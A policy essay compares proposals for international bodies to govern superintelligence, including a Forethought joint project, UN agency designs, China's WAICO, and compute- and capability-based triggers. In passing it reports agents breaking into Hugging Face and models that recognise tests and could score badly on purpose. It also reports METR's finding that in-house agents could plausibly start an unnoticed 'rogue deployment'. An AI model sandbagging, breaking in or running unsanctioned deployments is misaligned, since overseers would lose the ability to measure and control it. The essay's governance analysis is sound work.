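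Molotov's complaint would apply to Forethought's project. China would have to give up its largest training runs and rely on models that an American majority controlled, with no veto and no data centres of its own in the project. It would also have more to lose than the Soviet Union, which had no bomb in 1946, because Chinese companies already build models nearly as good as the best American ones.

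Other conditions are worse now. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, while the dangers of AI are harder to picture. Private companies develop AI, and it already earns money around the world. A country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from having more, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. But today's great powers know more about one another, and their economic systems are more compatible. Superintelligence might also escape its owner's control, which gives even the leading country a reason to cooperate if its leaders take the danger seriously.

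Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The nuclear inspections that began after 1957 support this, but they did not stop several countries from building bombs, and with superintelligence even one such failure could be too many.

### Power, theft and exclusion

Forethought's own *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) contains some of the best arguments against a single project. Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that merging Western developers would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. Without them, a few people could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to themselves. A monopoly would also have less reason to sell its best models,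 so everyone else would be left with weaker ones. Rules could require openness, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a project obey those rules once it had enormous power.

One version of the project would be closely tied to the US government. Foreign founders with kill switches and shares of the key would be a stronger check, at least until the host country seized the buildings. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds internal auditors, a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe independently of the project's managers, and plans for an attempted insider takeover. The auditors and the risk team can raise the alarm, but someone outside the project still needs the power to act on it.

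It is less clear whether a single project would reduce the risk of theft. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target, and rivals would try harder and sooner to steal from it. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and had about 130,000 workers at its peak. The project stayed secret from the public, but Soviet spies infiltrated it, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American one.

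A single project also means that one mistake could be decisive. More projects mean more chances to make it, however. Suppose that each of five developers has a 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligent system, that these chances are independent, and that one loss is enough for a catastrophe. The total risk is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A single project could be four times as likely to have an accident as each of five separate projects and still be slightly safer than the five combined. This advantage shrinks if all five would make the same mistake, because their risks then overlap. It disappears if the single project drives a country outside it to start a reckless programme of its own.

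Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond to a merged Western project by speeding up its own AI development and trying harder to steal the project's model weights. Friendly countries might also start their own projects. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could pool their computing power and train competitive frontier models within a few years. Europe did something similar with Airbus, partly to avoid depending on American aircraft.

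MacAskill's offer of profits, cheap access and respect for borders would reduce the temptation to race, and letting companies everywhere keep developing harmless AI would reduce it further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines an American-led project for allies with an international agency and an agreement that gives other countries advanced chips if they accept oversight. An outsider would still have to trust the project to keep its promises after building superintelligence, when nobody could force it to. China would be safer with its own kill switch, but the United States might not accept one even if its allies held it.

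## The case for a United Nations agency open to all countries

Forethought's joint project would offer most countries cheap access to AI and a small share of the profits, but no vote. Supporters of a United Nations agency argue that a technology that will affect everyone needs a governing body that every country can join. They want that body to widen access to AI as well as limit its dangers.

Very few countries build the most capable models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). If an American or Chinese developer lost control of a superintelligent system, people in Lesotho would be in as much danger as people in California, although they have no say over either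 developer. Even if nothing went wrong, their schools and hospitals would depend on models that a foreign government could cut off, as the US government did with Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

Supporters combine safety with access partly because a body that only imposed restrictions would attract few members. Nearly every country joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which offered countries without such weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise never to acquire the weapons. The IAEA helps these countries use the technology for purposes such as treating cancer.

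AI may need a similar offer. Before the UN's first global meeting on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which is help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. So wider access could persuade governments to join, even if it did not directly improve safety.

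The comparison with the IAEA became popular in spring 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon said he liked the idea, and later that year he appointed an advisory body of experts. In September 2024 the body declined to recommend an agency for the time being, but said governments might need one with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious. It said they should start with a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which the UN now has.

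### Proposals for an agency

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue that governments should now go further and design the agency. Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Hall, a British computer scientist, both worked on the UN's advisory body. Their article appeared four days after Altman called for an American-led forum on AI without mentioning the UN.

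Supporters of a United Nations agency see four faults in present arrangements. First, AI advances faster than governments can pass laws or hire regulators. Second, national rules differ, while the companies and the harms cross borders. Most countries cannot regulate frontier AI, so they adopt rules that others wrote. Third, the companies ask for trust but resist outside scrutiny and liability. Fourth, the countries that already have the chips, data and talent will capture most of the benefits unless there is a deliberate effort to share them.

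Chesterman and Hall's International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA) would collect evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and help governments build up their own regulators. It would give governments a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks, but it would not "license every model". The international network of AI institutes already works on shared tests, and the agency could bring those tests to countries that cannot afford an institute.

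The IAIA would resemble the IPCC and ICAO more than the IAEA, despite its name, because Chesterman and Hall do not ask for inspectors or penalties. It could help Zambia judge a model that a foreign company wants to sell to Zambian hospitals. But it could not stop anyone from training superintelligence, and it would learn of an alarming test result only if a developer or government chose to share it.

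Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and later the UN's human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018, have called for firmer rules. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, "from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases", and must do the same for AI. After the Seoul AI summit of 2024, Robinson asked for "binding, globally agreed regulations" in a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders. In September 2025, CoinGeek reported, both signed a public call for "red lines", things AI must never do or be used for. The call asked governments to agree on these red lines, and on ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments have not reached a worldwide agreement of this kind.

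The precedents for such an agency are encouraging up to a point. The World Health Organization eradicated smallpox during the Cold War, with Soviet vaccine and American money. But no government wanted smallpox to survive, whereas several want to be first to superintelligence. Chemical weapons are a closer match, because the 1997 convention bans them for all its members, including the great powers, and 193 countries have joined. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Yet Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, and Russia and China vetoed sanctions in the Security Council. Armies had also found chemical weapons less useful than other arms, which made them easier to give up.

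The most powerful UN body on offer is the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO), which Joel Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, designed for the Future of Life Institute. A treaty under UN auspices would give it three tasks:

1. Enforce a worldwide moratorium on any AGI development that it has not authorised.
2. Coordinate an international AGI research programme that takes in the leading existing projects.
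3. Supervise the use of AGI and distribute the benefits fairly.

The agency would combine MIRI's prohibition with a joint project and add guaranteed access for smaller countries. A General Assembly would set its direction, an Executive Council would run it and enforce its rules, and separate boards would oversee scientific standards and fairness. Its staff would track computing power and inspect facilities. Christoph expects major powers to join because they would share the leadership, and companies to join because they could still sell products.

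Christoph's technical threshold is much too low for this purpose. It counts training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days as AGI development. A petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, which has 86,400 seconds:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10²² FLOP

This threshold is less than a tenth of the level at which MIRI would ban training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and was far from AGI. A thousand AI chips of the mid-2020s could pass the threshold in about a day, so the IAIGO would spend much of its time authorising harmless models unless its members raised the limit.

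The timetable is also slow. Christoph allows two years for the legal groundwork and two more for pilot programmes, with full operation after five to seven years in all. If governments began in 2027, the moratorium might not be fully in force until 2034, later than every median forecast for automated AI research that MIRI's researchers cited.

The Club of Rome, a network of scientists and former officials, proposes a more cautious plan in *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*. The group asks for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, an observatory to give early warnings, a framework convention, and a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible.

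### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

The General Assembly created the UN's two new AI institutions in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. They cover only non-military AI, so a secret defence project to build superintelligence would fall outside their remit.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions of the world, who serve three-year terms. According to the United Nations, they serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Like the IPCC, it assesses existing research, but it can publish within months because governments do not have to approve its text.

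The panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. The report describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI but may find that it is too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health problems. On inequality, it concluded that countries need both access to AI and the capacity to influence how developers build it.

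Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. They call the report a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. This is sensible for a panel that needs the trust of rival states. But it leaves the hardest question, when to slow down or stop, to governments, and the UN has no other expert body that could answer it.

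Governments discussed the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Guterres called for a global system of governance, a pledge on child safety, controls on autonomous weapons, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised growth and AI adoption. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, wanted money and measurable progress on earlier promises (South Centre, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

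The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Its written result was a summary by the co-chairs, which noted broad support for narrowing the gap between countries, protecting children and human rights, and investing in computing power and skills. CADE's list of recurring themes does not include limits on the most capable models. Some participants in a later discussion at the Brookings Institution saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

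### China's action plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China presents itself as the defender of a UN-centred system. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposes that a UN-led organisation coordinate the development and regulation of AI, according to *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (Dzodin, 2025), a supportive opinion piece in the state-run *China Daily*. The plan also calls for shared technology, open-source cooperation, joint research, and help with education and infrastructure. On safety, it recommends assessing risks, testing, and sharing information about threats, but it sets no limit on how capable AI may become.

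China released the plan at a conference in Shanghai. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, spoke there and compared superintelligence to a tiger cub that grows more dangerous as it matures. He warned that people might eventually be unable to switch it off. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more followed within weeks. The full list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States, India or any EU country. By a Chinese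 estimate, the 37 members have nearly half the world's population.

WAICO is independent of the UN, although it promises to follow the UN Charter. Any state can join. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO's priorities are to support the UN's work, train people in developing countries, and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. It will also harmonise technical standards and support open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

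| | Chesterman and Hall's IAIA | Christoph's IAIGO | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A coalition at first | A treaty body under the UN | A treaty body outside the UN |
| Work on safety | Evidence, common tests, incident reports | Moratorium, inspections, testing | Technical standards, "safe and trustworthy" AI |
| Work on access | Help for national regulators, sharing of benefits | Guaranteed share of AGI's benefits | Training, technology, open-source models |
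| Power to stop a model | None proposed | Yes | None announced |
| Status | Proposal | Proposal | 37 signatories by August 2026 |

In August 2026 WAICO had not settled its leadership, and outsiders knew little about its funding. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), calls it mostly a container for help China was already giving to individual countries. President Xi Jinping has promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. Ten of WAICO's 29 founders are African, though some participants at Brookings dismissed it as a public relations exercise with few African members.

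Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 takes WAICO more seriously. He argues that an institution that trains officials and sets standards gradually decides what counts as good practice, and that China could use WAICO to make state control of information look normal.

WAICO offers very little on superintelligence so far. Neither the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the agreement nor SESEC's summary mentions superintelligence, limits on training or inspections. Blablová writes that WAICO treats AI safety largely as a matter of giving AI to countries that lack it. WAICO could still do some good by making its members test the models they adopt. Studies have found that users can bypass the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones, and required testing would give China's developers a reason to improve their models.

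### What leaders asked for in September 2026

Superintelligence received far more attention at the UN in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", as Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reports. A week later he wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

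World leaders then gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Aguirre lists what they and their guests asked for:

- On 21 September the scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control.
- On 22 September Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing" of AI and to warn against killer robots. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls, while Trump rejected international control altogether.
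- On 23 September Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

None of these requests, as Aguirre summarises them, was for a new agency. But Chesterman and Hall's IAIA would work on common tests and incident reports, so the heads of two frontier developers want some of the services it would provide. Aguirre himself demanded that every national government license developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market.

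### The objection that the UN is slow and weak

Governments promised a dialogue on AI in September 2024 but took almost two years to hold a two-day meeting. The next meeting is ten months after that. If AI agents keep improving at the rate the scientific panel found, the size of the software tasks they can handle will grow roughly three- to sixfold in those ten months.

A body with nearly 200 members also tends to settle for whatever the most reluctant members will accept. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns against creating a broad global agency without a specific mandate. The experts at Brookings doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a particular problem, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. One of them thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions. Guterres, who has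 promoted AI governance for years, is also leaving office. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe the moment as critical for AI governance.

Chesterman and Hall concede that UN processes are slow, so they would not wait for everyone. Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could start the agency with scientific institutions, civil society groups and willing companies, and others could join later. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not "hold the entire process hostage at the outset". Chesterman and Hall also deny that US-Chinese rivalry is the main obstacle. In their view, governments everywhere face the same problem of a powerful technology in private hands with little public oversight.

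GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* points out that rival states have solved shared problems before. One of its examples, protecting the ozone layer, supports starting small. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They restricted trade in ozone-depleting gases with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for alternatives. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world stopped making nearly all of these gases.

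That coalition had advantages that Chesterman and Hall's would lack. Its founders included the United States and the European Community, which made most of the gases, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. An AI agency might start without the two countries that have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Its members could still agree on tests and keep untested models out of their markets. But they might then lose some of the best models, and many of them would join mainly to get better access to AI.

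## Mandate: what the body would govern and when its powers would begin

The five plans differ on what a coordinating body should govern. The Super Intelligence Force would cover AI in general, as would Chesterman and Hall's UN agency. The FRONTIER Act covers the largest developers, while Forethought's project would cover large training runs that could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues' plan would control chips and research as well as models.

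Any power to stop development has to begin before superintelligence exists, and drafters have four main kinds of trigger to choose from.

| Trigger | What someone measures | Who could measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Developers, cloud companies, inspectors | The same amount produces more ability every year |
| Tested capability | Success at tasks such as hacking or AI research | Evaluators with access to the model | The model already exists, and the hardest abilities are the hardest to test |
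| Type of research | The content and purpose of a project | Employers, auditors, a national agency | Useful and dangerous research overlap |
| Distance from human ability | The gap between AI and skilled people | Evaluators who can recruit those people | Nobody has an agreed scale |

### Training compute

Unlike a test of a finished model, a compute limit can apply before training starts, without anyone having to guess what the model will be able to do. The developer knows how many chips it plans to use and for how long, and a cloud company or an inspector can check the total.

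Chips do less precise arithmetic faster, so a developer could shrink its computing total on paper by choosing a convenient unit. To prevent this, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses either the raw number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Its definition of training includes self-play, in which a model practises against itself, but leaves out prompting and other methods that don't change a model's parameters. This is a significant gap, because developers can now improve results by having a finished model do more computing on each problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a limit on training doesn't restrict that.

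The larger problem is that developers need less compute every year to reach the same ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold a year. Researchers often express such gains as "effective compute", which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years:

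effective compute = actual compute × gᵗ

With g = 6, a training run at a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP reaches after two years:

10²⁴ × 6² = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A legal training run would then produce a model that matched one that had once taken 36 times as much compute. To keep legally trained models from becoming more capable, the body would have to cut its limit to about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than three times the level below which Scher and colleagues would let anyone train freely.

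Estimates of g vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold a year, which means about 1,000 H100 chips could do in 2024 what had taken 10,000 in 2022. The median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is about tenfold, but its individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its figure by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability.

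| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10²⁴ run equals after two years | Time until a 10²⁴ run equals a 10²⁶ run at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 10²⁶ | 2 years |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 13 months |

A worldwide cap might erode more slowly than this, because some improvements help mainly in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two such improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a breakdown in which changes that depend on scale account for all but about 2.6-fold of a 6,930-fold gain since 2012. If nobody could train above 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could not benefit from new methods that need larger runs.

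Under a compute cap, researchers could still invent many methods that don't need much compute. Even a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have allowed half of the innovations behind two leading models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. *The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, argues that in the extreme case a single consumer chip might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would make compute limits close to useless.

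A body that relies on a compute limit needs the power to lower it quickly, probably more than once a year. The FRONTIER Act lets its Under Secretary raise the limit but not lower it.

### Tested capability

A trigger based on a model's capabilities is closer to what people worry about than one based on compute. A model that can break into a power grid is dangerous however much compute its developer used.

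METR's "time horizon" is the best-known general measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are and not how long the model works on them, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method: professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, the model attempts each one several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

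p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, a model with a 20-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about two hours at 80%. A law that used this measure would have to specify the success rate.

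METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR also warns in its title that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human completion times are estimates because the new tasks are so long. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

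Tasks that need judgement are harder still, because no program can mark the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score them. Staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, though every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how quickly models are improving at them. Judgement, such as the ability to choose a good research direction, would matter for building superintelligence.

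Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that recent models increasingly distinguish alignment tests from ability tests, often because the environment looks fake. Such a model could in principle score badly on purpose when a good score would lead to restrictions.

These problems would matter much more in court than they do in research. In March 2026, METR put the horizon of an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the estimate falls to about seven hours without the tasks that METR had made public, and to nine hours if one counts every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The second change improves the model's record but lowers its score because it makes the curve steeper. If the law had set a limit of ten hours, Anthropic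 would have had a strong case that the model was below it.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of growth at METR's doubling rate.

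A regulator could allow for this by setting the trigger well below the danger point. Suppose experts expected loss of control to become plausible at a horizon of, to take an invented figure, 400 hours. Dividing by 2.3 to allow for measurement error gives about 174 hours. To get six months' notice when horizons double every 3.6 months, the regulator would divide by another 3.2, which puts the trigger at about 55 hours. The best public models would reach that trigger in under four months.

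This calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that the same tests stay meaningful, but there are reasons to doubt both. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

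Capability triggers should use several tests of specific dangerous abilities, and a general measure such as the time horizon should serve as a warning that those tests need updating. Evaluators would also have to work quickly. A set of METR's tests takes at least one to two weeks to run, and evaluators can run it only after a model has been trained.

### Type of research

A body could instead regulate what researchers are trying to do. This would cover ideas that need little compute, and it could apply before anyone builds the resulting model. The draft treaty's list of relevant methods covers model designs, ways of choosing and generating data, training algorithms, ways of splitting work between chips, and any methods people invent later.

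The breadth is deliberate, but it creates a problem for ordinary researchers. A hospital that needs a model to learn from scarce patient records and a company trying to build superintelligence both want better training methods. Regulators of research would have to judge where an unfinished idea might lead, whereas an inspector can count chips without knowing much about AI.

A narrower trigger would be how much AI speeds up AI research, since many people expect superintelligence to arrive that way. METR tried to measure this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, the study suggested that AI might be doubling the company's pace of progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how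 to interpret what they saw. A regulator would need a legal right to the data, and might still not get a clear answer.

### Distance from human ability

OpenAI's proposed limit relative to people needs a scale, and existing measures run into trouble close to the level where a limit would matter.

METR's time horizon already compares models with people, but the result depends on which people. Its testers have about five years of relevant experience on average and know nothing about the project, so METR compares them to new hires. Someone who has worked on the software for years would often be much faster. When no tester can complete a task, METR has to estimate how long a person would take, and that estimate has little meaning for tasks far beyond human ability.

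AI's abilities are also uneven across fields. A limit that applied as soon as AI was far ahead of humans in any one field would have taken effect decades ago, since computers passed the best human chess players in the 1990s, though that created no need for a treaty. Requiring AI to be far ahead in every field would delay the limit until superintelligence arrived. Drafters would have to choose the fields that matter, such as hacking, persuasion, weapons design and AI research, which would again mean testing specific capabilities.

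Chess ratings extend beyond human players because programs can play one another and every game has a result. There is no similar contest that anyone would want to hold for running an economy or planning a war.

### The time needed to found an agency

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, and the IAEA's statute took effect on 29 July 1957. That is about 44 months. At METR's rate of doubling:

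44 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 12 doublings, and 2¹² = 4,096

Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, twelve doublings lead to about 110,000 hours, or 55 years of full-time work by one person.

This illustrates how slow diplomacy is compared with AI; it is not a forecast. METR has no 55-year tasks and could never time anyone on one. Its trend covers mostly software tasks whose answers a program can check. The doubling time could lengthen if chips or money ran short, or shorten if AI took over more of the research. Fithian's finding also means that the twelve doublings may not be equally difficult.

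Setting up a body could also take more or less than 44 months. WAICO went from proposal to signing in a year, or about three doublings, though its lack of enforcement powers probably made it easier to sign. Enforceable rules tend to take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models more than five years later. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not get its main job until 1970, when the treaty that committed most countries to its inspections took effect.

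### Internal, military and open-weight models

A mandate must specify which developers and uses fall outside it, as well as what triggers the body's powers. The plans differ sharply on what to exclude.

| Plan | Models used only inside a company | Military systems | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Covered | Lawful federal activity excluded from the definition of catastrophic risk | Covered before release |
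| EU AI Act | Mostly outside | Exempt if exclusively military | Covered if they pose systemic risk |
| Agreement by Scher and colleagues | Covered | Covered, with more automated checks | Limits on new training; old models stay in use |
| Forethought's project | Covered above its limit | Covered above its limit | Free below its limit |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Can discuss, no powers | Outside | Can discuss, no powers |

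Leaving out internal models would be a serious mistake, because developers use their strongest models before selling them and may never sell some of them. METR has tested the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without any person knowing. A law that applies only when a model goes on sale would miss this risk. With superintelligence, the danger could arise while a company is using AI to design its next model.

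Governments exempt military systems because defence ministries do not want foreigners, or even their own civilian regulators, inspecting their weapons. But such an exemption would let a ministry take over a company's laboratory and continue its work. Compute limits have an advantage here because 10²⁴ FLOP is the same amount for a civilian or a military model, and an inspector could confirm the total without learning what the model is for.

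One compromise would exempt military use of AI models but not military training of them, so that armies could adapt approved models as long as they stayed below the limit on further training. There is reason for caution even about that, because a similar exemption in nuclear inspections has long caused concern. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a country without nuclear weapons take uranium out of inspection to fuel submarines, and diplomats have worried for decades that a country will use this to hide a bomb programme.

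The body has to act on open-weight models before they are published, because it cannot act afterwards. A release threshold helps only if the tests can show what a model could do after others modify it. Scher and colleagues' lower limit for further training would restrict some of this modification, but a small team with a few chips can stay under it. Such a team can also do more each year, as the same few chips become able to add more ability to a model that anyone can download.

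WAICO's members want more open-source AI, while MIRI would ban new models well below the current frontier. A single worldwide mandate covering open-weight models therefore looks unlikely for now. Countries might at least agree to test the largest open-weight models before release.

### Acting now or waiting for a warning sign

Opponents of early powers can point to false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A body that had banned models of that size would have prevented much useful work and added very little safety. Early rules can also rely on the wrong measure, and good rules become easier to write with each year of experience. Naam's figures support some patience, since AI does much worse on real research than the famous charts imply. There is also a political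 argument for waiting, since governments took far more notice after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents than they had after years of written warnings.

Waiting is safe only under a particular condition:

warning time > time to found the body + time to decide and act

If no body exists yet, the first item on the right could be several years. If the body already exists, has inspectors and knows where the chips are, that item is zero, and the rest might take days. Waiting to use powers is therefore very different from waiting to create them. Even people who consider a halt premature have good reason to want the chip registers, test laboratories and legal rights of access in place, because these are slow to build and cost little compared with a ban.

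The remaining dispute is about powers to stop training. Governments could write them into law now and have them take effect at a named trigger. This would suit people who expect clear warnings. Scher and colleagues don't expect clear warnings, and OpenAI's failure to notice the break-ins gives their view some support, since a trigger is no use if nobody notices it. While the powers were dormant, companies close to the trigger would also lobby to have it raised.

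Some evidence could change reasonable people's minds on this question. According to Faisal, Naam's gap between test results and real work has roughly tripled since June. If it keeps widening, there is more time than METR's chart suggests. The case for immediate limits becomes much stronger if horizons for real research inside the companies begin to double every few months. It also becomes much stronger if AI both speeds up research at Anthropic or its rivals well beyond the factor of two that METR's study suggested and makes each round of improvement faster than the last. Better measurements of efficiency in small training runs would also help. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a government that delays for two years can still set a compute limit that works, but if it improves sixtyfold a year, the chips the government needs to watch may already be in people's homes by then.

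## Membership: who would belong and who would decide

A limit on training binds only the states that accept it, so founders have to choose whose agreement to seek first. Scher and colleagues would start with two countries and Forethought with nine, while a UN agency would be open to every country. A small group can agree quickly and keep secrets. But any country with enough chips could build a dangerous system, and a state that had no say in the rules has less reason to follow them.

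### How few countries might be enough

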